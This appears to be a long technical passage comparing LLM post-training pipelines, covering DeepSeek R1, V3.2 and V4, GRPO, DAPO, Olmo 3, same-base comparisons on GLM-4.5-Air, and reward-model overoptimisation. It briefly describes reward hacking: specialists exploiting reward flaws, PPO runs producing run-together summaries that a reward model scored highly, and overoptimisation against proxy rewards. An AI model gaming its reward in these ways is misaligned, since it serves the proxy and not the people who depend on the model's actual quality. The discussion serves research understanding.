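DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four steps:

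1. SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a bonus for staying in one language.
3. SFT on answers chosen by rejection sampling, mixed with writing and other non-reasoning data.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks together, with preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Like Meta, DeepSeek went back to the base model for the SFT in step 3, so the reinforcement learning in step 2 affected the final model through the answers that the resulting model had produced.

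The algorithm in steps 2 and 4 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model generates a group of answers to each question, 16 in step 2, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Correct answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

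The KL penalty also works differently from the one in InstructGPT. In step 2, DeepSeek replaced the reference model (π₀ in the earlier formulas) with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement. Academic studies of overoptimisation often plot quality against the KL distance from a fixed starting model, but a run with a moving reference has no single such distance.

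DeepSeek's published compute figures show how quickly post-training's share of compute grew. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours spent on V3, or about 0.2 per cent. R1 took 147,000 hours on the same type of chip: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create SFT data and 41,000 for R1 itself. That is 29 times the hours spent on V3's post-training, and about 5 per cent of the hours spent on V3 before post-training.

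| Model | Post-training compute (H800 GPU hours) | Compared with V3's training before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 | 5.3% |

Both figures are incomplete. V3's post-training transferred reasoning ability from a model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours can't include that model's own training if it took anywhere near as many hours as R1's. The R1 table counts only H800 hours, so it omits the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on another chip. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, R1's 147,000 hours cost $294,000. A well-funded university could pay for one such run, but probably not for the repeated runs needed to compare methods.

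### Specialists in DeepSeek-V3.2

For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the same base model for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, and also covered writing and general question answering. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training data for the final model. A model trained on that data scored only slightly below the specialists, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that further reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap.

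This further training was a single GRPO stage that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek mixed them because a model trained on one skill after another tends to forget the earlier ones. There were about 85,000 agent tasks, including 24,667 in coding and 50,275 in search. For the general agent tasks, DeepSeek kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer to a question fails.

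Some of the difficulties came from the architecture. V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its internal parts for each token. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can activate different parts for the same text, which destabilises training. DeepSeek made training use the same parts that were activated during generation, and calls this crucial for stability. The problem doesn't arise in academic experiments on small models without this architecture. A group that ran GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model without the fix could wrongly blame the algorithm for the instability.

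### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek abandoned the mixed stage in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that multi-teacher on-policy distillation replaced it entirely. DeepSeek still trains specialists with SFT and GRPO, now more than ten of them, but the final model learns by writing its own answers and matching the specialists' token probabilities on them. The training minimises this loss:

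L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ )

Here π_θ is the student, the model that DeepSeek will release, π_Eᵢ is specialist number i, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. D_KL is the KL divergence again. At one position in an answer it equals

D_KL = Σᵥ π_θ(v) log( π_θ(v) / π_E(v) )

where v runs over every token that could come next, more than 100,000 of them.

In an invented example with three possible tokens, the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the specialist gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0, or about 0.32. The positive contribution comes from the second token, which has a much higher probability under the student than under the specialist. A token that the student almost never chooses adds almost nothing to the divergence, whatever probability the specialist gives it, because each term is weighted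 by the student's probability.

A method that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote and rewards it with log( π_E / π_θ ). In the example, the reward is 0.47 for the first token, −1.39 for the middle one and 0 for the last. On average, the reward is −0.32 and pushes the student in the right direction, but single samples vary a good deal. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the sum over the whole vocabulary instead. *MiMo-V2-Flash*, Xiaomi's report on an earlier model, describes a different approach. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's specialists supply token-level rewards, which the training can combine with rewards for correct final answers.

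Read literally, DeepSeek's formula makes the student imitate every specialist on every prompt. The accompanying text instead describes a student that follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

This loss includes no human preferences or reward model, but preferences can still shape the specialists that the student copies. If a specialist had learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, the student could learn the same behavior without receiving that reward. An open experiment that trains one model directly against one reward model corresponds to the specialists' training, but not to the final stage.

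### How industrial recipes disagree

The labs have not settled on one recipe that open groups could aim at. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) summarise the training stages of the main models whose makers published those stages. Finbarr Timbers worked with Lambert at the Allen Institute on Olmo 3, its open reasoning model.

| Model (2026) | Stages after the base model | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
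|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | SFT, about six specialists, distillation | Yes; the first to use it, by this account |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists, distillation | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | SFT, more than ten specialists, distillation | Yes, in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Three specialists, SFT on their outputs, final reinforcement learning | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | SFT on text, reinforcement learning on text and images | Not mentioned |
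| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks in turn | No; distils between its own stages |

GLM-5's team trained it on one skill after another, which DeepSeek's V3.2 team had avoided for fear that the model would forget earlier skills. DeepSeek's own reports also disagree about mixed reinforcement learning. The V3.2 report credits it with balancing the different skills, while *DeepSeek-V4* lists it among the methods that often degrade performance. Both statements may be right for their own pipelines, since V4 had more specialist models to combine.

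The labs also report different results from merging specialists. DeepSeek says that V3.2 caught up with its specialists. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the conversation that the slides accompanied, Timbers reads a table in NVIDIA's report as showing that the merged model usually remains noticeably below the specialists, though Lambert says he can't fully make out what the columns mean. Lambert also reads out NVIDIA's finding that specialists from substantially different training pipelines do not merge well. NVIDIA suspects that different SFT data gives the teacher and student different reasoning habits, so the student writes text on which the teacher gives poor guidance.

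Even basic settings are in dispute, including temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is. Timbers recalls that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports both recommend changing it during reinforcement learning, but in opposite directions. He does not say which report recommends which, and his remark, made in conversation, is weak evidence of what either report says. *DeepSeek-R1* gives DeepSeek's temperature as 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, where higher values produced incoherent text.

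Some of this variety may come from how companies write their reports, and Lambert warns that two labs could be closer in practice than their descriptions suggest. But the companies that disclose their recipes merge skills in at least three ways, so an open result can hardly represent a single frontier recipe. A claim about closed labs needs to hold across these variants or be explicitly limited to one of them.

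### Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and the size of the organisation

Tülu 3 runs SFT, DPO and RLVR once each, in that order. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same three stages for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, but adds new data for each stage and extends RLVR beyond mathematics and code.

Lambert, who helped build both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks Tülu 3 was more representative of lab post-training. In the Interconnects conversation, he says that Tülu 3 was simpler than lab pipelines but probably close to them in outcome, while Olmo 3's recipe "is not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing". Timbers points out that DeepSeek-V3, which appeared about a month after Tülu 3, used a very similar recipe with more compute.

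In late 2024, every stage of Tülu 3 had a counterpart in at least one industrial report. DeepSeek-V3 combined SFT with reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3 did, though DPO does not appear in DeepSeek's summary. Llama 3 used SFT and DPO, but over six rounds. By the time Olmo 3 appeared, DeepSeek was training specialists in six domains and merging them, and the open recipe had no corresponding stage.

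Lambert attributes the Allen Institute's choice of three clear stages to the size of the organisation. The institute wanted to beat Llama 3's post-training but could not add people as Meta could, so it chose stages that a small group could run. Specialist models suit a large company because a separate team can work on each, and the slides by Lambert and Timbers list this among the reasons multi-teacher distillation spread. According to Lambert, Olmo 3 already strained the institute's capacity.

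Size was probably not the only cause. Lambert also says the team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's, which was easier but in his view left less room for improvement. He doubts R1's approach would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3, which has 7 or 32 billion parameters. A company training models of that size might have made a similar choice.

The conversation is valuable testimony about Olmo from people who worked on it. Its account of the labs relies mainly on published reports, so it is much stronger evidence about disclosed pipelines than about those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The slides, which Lambert prepared with AI assistance, also simplify Llama 2's training by showing every round as rejection sampling followed by PPO. According to *Llama 2*, Meta added PPO only after the fourth round.

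### How one stage changes another

DeepSeek tested R1 after each of the four steps in its pipeline, so readers can see how much a result depends on the step at which it is measured. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1: SFT | Step 2: RL | Step 3: SFT | Step 4: RL (final R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
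| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferences of an AI judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

A team choosing between R1-Zero and the step 1 model by AIME score would pick R1-Zero, which leads by 19 points. But the pipeline that began with the step 1 model ended slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and far ahead on following instructions. R1-Zero stayed ahead through the final step on the other mathematics test and on science questions. The comparison is only suggestive, because DeepSeek does not report putting R1-Zero itself through steps 2 to 4.

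The size of reinforcement learning's effect varies just as much between steps. It raised the AIME score by 15 points in step 2 and by 1.7 in step 4, but raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points in step 2 and by 25.5 in step 4. According to DeepSeek, this is because most of the gain in reasoning had already happened by step 4, while preference rewards and general instructions were introduced only in that step. A paper that measured only one of these steps could therefore accurately report either a large effect on mathematics or almost none, depending on the step.

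In *Olmo 3*'s open recipe, RLVR improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT. Testing RLVR only on an SFT model would therefore have underestimated what it adds to the full pipeline.

Under GRPO, a weaker model can be the better starting point. If a checkpoint solves 60 per cent of problems but gives the same answer to a problem every time, each group of 16 answers is all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A checkpoint that solves each problem half the time scores only 50 per cent, but a typical group contains eight right and eight wrong answers, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so the model can learn from every problem. Real checkpoints are less extreme, but choosing an SFT model by its test score alone ignores how much its answers vary.

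The source of the SFT data also matters. Meta found that its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on coding data written by a stronger model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data did not help, and could do harm, until Meta added feedback from running the code. By Lambert's account, most of Olmo 3's SFT data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Open groups can usually find a stronger model to learn from, but a lab that already has the strongest model cannot, so it may not get the same gain from SFT on model-written answers.

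Lambert has a related guess about why DPO has largely disappeared from industrial reports. He thinks SFT data from another company's models differs greatly from what the base model would write, which leaves small flaws for DPO to fix. Labs that produce SFT data with earlier versions of their own model have fewer of these flaws to fix. If he is right, DPO can improve Olmo 3 but be a waste of effort at DeepSeek. Timbers is less sure that labs dropped preference training for good reasons. He notes that NVIDIA saw large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super, and suspects that labs made some of the changes more because of fashion than because of careful tests.

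Interactions like these are also an argument for simple recipes. With three stages, a research group can leave one out, swap two, or repeat one with different data and see what changes. With ten specialists, testing each one's contribution would take ten more runs of the final stage, and testing how they affect one another would take still more. Lambert observes that a complex pipeline is hard to modify and study even when its makers describe it in full. He would like NVIDIA to release its specialists so that outsiders could study the merging step without paying to train them.

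Olmo 3 can therefore be better than a lab's pipeline for finding out why something happens, even if it represents that pipeline poorly. Only a test in a pipeline with the added rounds, specialists and distillation that a lab uses can show whether the cause still matters there.

### Reward models as one source among several

In InstructGPT, the learned reward model supplied the reward for every answer in reinforcement learning. In R1, rewards also came from programs that check answers and from a rule about language. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, and its safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scores single answers instead of comparing two, so it does not use the Bradley–Terry formula.

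For general tasks, V3.2 was trained with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses each answer against criteria written for that prompt. V4 drops conventional reward models that output a single number. Instead, the model being trained also judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this works better and needs only a small set of human annotations.

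Some developers use no preference rewards in reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR and explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in its data. The developers did not want noise from a learned reward model to dominate the training signal.

A standard academic RLHF experiment, with a Bradley–Terry reward model and PPO, resembles most of InstructGPT's training but only the last part of R1's, and it has no close counterpart in V4. If such an experiment shows that a reward model favours long answers, researchers have good reason to check whether a judge with written criteria does the same. But V4's judge learns from different data and changes along with the model it scores, so the experiment cannot predict whether the judge would favour long answers, or how strongly.

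## Open recipes run on the same base model as a lab's release

Comparing documents shows where an open recipe differs from a lab's, but not how much each difference matters. Trying to reproduce the lab's result tests this more directly, because if the reproduction falls short, researchers can add changes one at a time and see which ones close the gap. The test is stricter when both sides start from the same base model, because any difference in scores then comes from post-training or evaluation.

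### Re-running OpenAI's summarisation work

Nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild InstructGPT, but the company released the datasets, the code and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model from a 2020 project that used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt this pipeline on Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose summarisation because summaries are short, which makes training faster and bad answers easier to recognise.

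Huang and colleagues list 25 details that a faithful copy has to get right. Several concern the token that marks the end of a text. The reward model produces a score at every position, but its training fits only the score at the end marker, so a summary without that marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which teaches the model to finish in time. Open code often uses the same token to mark the end and to fill unused space in a batch. Training that ignores the filler then ignores the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop. A researcher who missed this could attribute the resulting long summaries to RLHF's tendency to lengthen answers.

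Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the model gives the same text a different probability each time, so both the KL penalty and PPO's comparison of the old and new models become unreliable.

OpenAI's code clarified some details that its paper did not. For example, the paper's formula for the starting weights of the reward model's last layer omits a square root that the code includes, a difference of a factor of 45 for a network 2,048 units wide. It remained unclear how OpenAI got the million training episodes it reported from only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues guessed that it had reshuffled and reused the posts about eight and a half times.

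The rebuilt pipeline reproduced OpenAI's main trend, in which larger models did better at every stage. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The two larger models also beat OpenAI's released model, though both are at least twice its size. These results are good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, because the base models differ and OpenAI used human judges. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose longer summaries, although PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length.

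Two runs of the smallest model failed. They earned higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, which the reward model apparently scored highly. Huang and colleagues had trained each model size with four random seeds, so the same code and data produced both working models and these failures. A group that did only one run might have reported either outcome as the result of PPO at this scale.

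### How DAPO caught up with DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not publish the training code for R1, so groups that tried to reproduce it had to guess more. DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and reported 47 per cent on AIME 2024. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model with plain GRPO and reached 30 per cent. After a series of changes, they reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

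| Change, each added to those above it | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The first change matters because a model that reasons at length often reaches the token limit before it finishes its answer. If training counts every unfinished answer as wrong, it punishes reasoning that may have been sound. Yu and colleagues later added a length penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

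The second change raises the upper limit on how much PPO and GRPO reward an increase in a token's probability. Both methods usually stop rewarding the increase once it reaches 20 per cent in one update, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28 per cent. After ten updates at the limit, the rare token would reach 0.118 instead of 0.062. Under the usual limit, the model soon gave nearly identical answers to some questions and stopped exploring.

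Plain GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer, so gibberish in long answers is barely penalized. Weighting all tokens equally removes this imbalance. This change added only one point but made training more stable.

The last change produced the largest gain. Yu and colleagues kept sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more questions, and those questions give GRPO no training signal.

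These changes were enough to match DeepSeek's result, but the table is not evidence that DeepSeek used any of them. Yu and colleagues suspect that the R1 paper omitted critical details. Part of the original gap may also come from differences in the training data, since they had to build their own set of 17,000 problems, rewritten so that every answer is a whole number. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which they were added, so the last one might not have added eight points if it had come first. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so some of the gains on this base model may not come from the method.

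A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a lab's claim. If the team had stopped at 30, its result would have seemed to refute DeepSeek's 47, even though the method needed only a few adjustments. A successful replication is more informative, because it shows that the result does not depend on anything only DeepSeek has.

### Three post-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air

DAPO reproduced a single training stage and measured it on one mathematics test. Other groups have post-trained a lab's base model from start to finish and compared the result with the lab's own release. Lambert and colleagues post-trained the Llama 3.1 base models to make Tülu 3, and reported that it surpassed Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Meta's six rounds of training were thus unnecessary for that level of performance on the tests that Lambert and colleagues chose. But Tülu 3 appeared four months after Meta's models,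 which is enough time in this field for new data and methods to appear.

Two such comparisons use the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The company Prime Intellect trained it with SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the resulting model scored 69.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, 8 per cent above Z.ai's release. Amazon followed in September 2026 with *Rufus-Air*, which documents eight stages of post-training on the same base model.

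| Stage | Training material | Source of the reward | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets | None | 512 |
| Reasoning | Pool of 121,161 maths, science and puzzle prompts | Programs | 64 |
| Coding | 29,405 problems | Tests run on the code | 256 |
| Instruction following | 14,000 single prompts, 13,000 conversations | Programs and an AI judge | 64 |
| General agent | About 2,000 tasks with simulated services | Programs | 128 |
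| Coding agent | About 4,000 tasks | Tests run on the result | 128 |
| Search agent | About 2,200 questions | AI judge | 128 |
| RLHF | 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF | Open reward model | 72 |

Amazon trained with the hardest-to-game rewards first and the learned reward model last, so that the model had little time to exploit the reward model's flaws. It commissioned no new human annotation. Amazon describes the computing needs as small enough for teams outside frontier labs, but few universities could meet them. The SFT run alone used 512 H200 chips for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU hours, which is more than DeepSeek used for R1 with older chips. Amazon continued from a checkpoint slightly past the midpoint of the run, so about half of it turned out to be unnecessary.

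Amazon tested all three models itself. The table gives seven of its 20 results, in per cent.

| Test | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (unfamiliar, checkable instructions) | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| AIME 25 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| Tau2-Telecom (customer service with tools) | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
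| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (AI judge) | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

Rufus-Air beat Z.ai's release on 19 of the 20 tests, but some of the margins are too small to mean much. AIME has 30 problems, so a lead of 4.1 points is little more than one problem. Amazon also found that two runs of an identical checkpoint could differ by 4.6 points when the model had eight attempts at each problem. The scores in the table average 32 attempts, which makes them steadier, but they still cover only 30 problems.

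Amazon's testing confirmed that INTELLECT-3 beats Z.ai's model in contest programming, with a lead of 10.5 points. But that result overstates how well INTELLECT-3 compares overall, because it scored higher than Z.ai's model on eight of the 20 tests and lower on 12, including both tests of formal instruction following.

Rufus-Air scored lower than Z.ai's release only on the creative writing test, even though the RLHF stage raised its score from 38.6 to 53.0. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts harmed coding and instruction following in this stage, though Amazon gives no figures for the harm. Amazon responded by removing the examples whose recorded responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. With prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Amazon attributes this to the 8-billion-parameter reward model, which could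 not score such complex requests reliably. A lab with a better reward model might find the same prompts useful.

### Later dates, chosen targets and test conditions

*Rufus-Air* argues that differences between models with the same base "isolate the recipe". That is correct, but a recipe depends on the methods and data available when it was written. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 dates from August 2025, 13 months before Amazon's. In those months, other groups published better training methods, several of the datasets Amazon used, and the simulated services in which Amazon trained its general agent. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that Amazon's team would have beaten Z.ai's in 2025, or that Z.ai still trains in the same way.

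Amazon also knew which tests it would report. It tuned the reasoning stage against GPQA. In the coding stage, it kept the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score, 75.9 at step 33. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate a model's ability. The overstatement was probably small, though, because the finished model scored 76.4 in a separate evaluation with a somewhat different procedure. For instruction following, Amazon generated thousands of prompts with constraints that a program can check. IFBench uses the same kind of prompt but with unfamiliar constraints, so a high score still requires some generalisation. However, Z.ai may have cared less about this skill. Amazon observes that its recipe improved the model most where it applied the most training signal.

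Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Amazon searched its SFT data for overlaps with the tests and removed 4,187 examples, most of them from one synthetic collection of terminal tasks. It acknowledges that such filters cannot rule out all leakage.

The test conditions may favour Rufus-Air as well. For most of the agent tests, Amazon ran every model in the software it had used to train Rufus-Air, so the other two had to work in unfamiliar software. Such choices can change scores considerably. In the customer-service tests, another AI model plays the customer, and changing that model moved some scores by up to 23.7 points. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Rufus-Air lost 10.7 points without the scratchpad it used for notes. Effects of this size could explain Rufus-Air's 15-point lead on SWE-bench, but hardly its 60-point lead on Tau2-Telecom.

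### Training data written by lab models

Amazon used no teacher model of its own, but the public datasets in its SFT stage contain a lot of text generated by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Amazon also used GPT-OSS-120B to filter the reasoning and coding problems for reinforcement learning, dropping every problem the model failed to solve.

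*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on a proprietary model's answers picked up its style, persona and way of following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble noticing this gap, so their ratings of general quality made the copies look closer to the original than they were.

Before any reinforcement learning, Rufus-Air's SFT checkpoint scored 90.8 per cent on AIME 25, against 84.2 for Z.ai's finished release, and 57.8 against 33.6 on IFBench. Of the five tests that Amazon reports for this checkpoint, it trailed Z.ai's release only on GPQA, by 5.7 points. Imitation can now transfer a good deal of problem-solving ability, at least in mathematics, and the evidence for this comes from a program that checks the answers rather than from crowdworkers' impressions.

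Amazon's result does not show which change since 2023 was responsible for its success. Amazon trained on millions of examples that include long reasoning traces as well as final answers, and it started from a far stronger base model than LLaMA, which the 2023 copies used. The 2023 paper attributed much of the gap between open models and ChatGPT to the base model, and predicted that a group with an equally good base could easily mimic another model's persona and behaviour without expensive annotation. Amazon had the same base as Z.ai, so its success fits that prediction.

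Imitation also makes it harder to learn about labs from open recipes. Rufus-Air contains some of the effects of OpenAI's post-training without having gone through OpenAI's process. If it hedges or refuses like an OpenAI model, the cause may be text that GPT-OSS-120B wrote rather than Amazon's reward signals. An observer could wrongly attribute this behaviour to RLHF and take the resemblance to OpenAI's model as confirmation.

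Scores that depend on such data are also weak evidence of how the first lab reached them. DeepSeek had to train R1 before others could copy its reasoning. An open group may spend little to match a lab because the lab has already paid for the discovery. The group's spending would then be a poor guide to what the lab spent.

### Equal scores and unmeasured behaviour

Two models can get the same score on a benchmark and still differ greatly. Rufus-Air and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super have different base models and different recipes, but both score 42.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Their GPQA scores are also close, with Rufus-Air answering 75.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Nemotron 3 Super 75.9 per cent. They may miss the same quarter of the GPQA questions, but if they miss entirely different ones, then one model is right and the other wrong on about 48 per cent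 of the test.

*DAPO* and DeepSeek's Qwen experiment provide a similar example from a shared base model. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason has to move far from its starting point. DeepSeek describes using such a penalty for R1. If it also used one in the Qwen experiment, the two procedures treated drift in opposite ways and ended three points apart. Training could therefore have moved the two models by quite different amounts, even though their scores are close.

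The greatest uncertainty is about behaviour that no one tested. Amazon's 20 tests cover instructions, writing, reasoning, coding, search and the use of tools. None of them measures flattery, honesty about uncertainty, or how often a model refuses harmful and harmless requests. Amazon wanted the RLHF stage to make answers more harmless but reports no test of whether it did. It also reduced the number of instruction-following examples in which the right response was to decline, so that the model would not learn to refuse too often. Z.ai may have made other choices, so the two models could differ widely in the behaviours that researchers usually study with open RLHF models, and the table would not show it.

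### What a same-base comparison establishes

Z.ai's release scored only 33.6 per cent on IFBench, while Rufus-Air, which was trained from the same base model, scored 76.9. The base model's size and pretraining therefore can't explain the release's low score. A lab's release doesn't show the most its base model can do, and its weaknesses may reflect the lab's priorities or timing.

Comparing several post-trained versions of one base model also shows which abilities are most sensitive to post-training. The three GLM models' scores span 47.6 points on instruction following (IFBench) and 4.5 points on mathematics (AIME 25). How well a model of this size follows instructions therefore depends largely on its post-training recipe. All three teams may have trained hard on mathematics and reached similar scores, so the small spread there does not show that post-training matters little.

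Rufus-Air's scores also show that a team can reach this level from this base model without private human preference data or Z.ai's unpublished methods, provided it has the outputs of other labs' models and several hundred GPUs. This weakens any claim that a lab's performance at this level must depend on private data or unpublished methods, even if Z.ai did use some.

The comparison is much less useful for ranking individual methods, because the two recipes differ in data, algorithms, stages and date. For example, Rufus-Air's 15-point lead on SWE-bench Verified must predate the stage that trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning, since the model scored 65.6 before that stage, rose to 67.8 during it, and was back at 65.6 when training ended. The lead may come from the half a million coding-agent examples in the SFT data, but Amazon did not test the earlier checkpoints.

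Amazon ran one controlled comparison in its search stage, between two versions of GRPO that differed in a single setting. The standard version divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If one answer in 16 beats the rest, its advantage is 3.75 whether the judge scored it a full point higher or only a tenth of a point. With an inconsistent AI judge, the model then learns as much from grading noise as from real success. Without the division, the model scored higher at every matched check, ending at 64.8 per cent on held-out questions when the standard version was at 58.7. Because only one setting changed, this pair of runs is better evidence of why a method works than the whole comparison with Z.ai, although it covers only one base model and one kind of task.

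Outsiders cannot make a same-base comparison for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies do not release the base weights.

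## Controlled experiments on model size, reward-model size and compute

An outsider without a leading model's base weights can still study how the effects of training change as models grow. If an effect follows a regular trend across small models, the trend may predict what happens in a large one. To test this, researchers change one quantity, such as the size of the reward model, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the trend predicts the result of a run outside the original range. People at AI companies run most of the large experiments of this kind, because training a model at several sizes costs far more than training it once.

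### Overoptimisation against a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive because they have to judge the model's answers at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard, treating its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

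They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning, in this case PPO, changes the model itself. For each method they fitted a curve to the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model scores 0, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Each method has its own a and b.

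Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b, where the score is a²/4b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, and the score is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the score is b times d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20, and the score is 1.79.

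Gao and colleagues found that *b* falls smoothly as the reward model grows, and that *a* hardly changes for reinforcement learning. Suppose a larger reward model lowers *b* by a fifth for both methods and leaves *a* at 1.

| Method | Reward model | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
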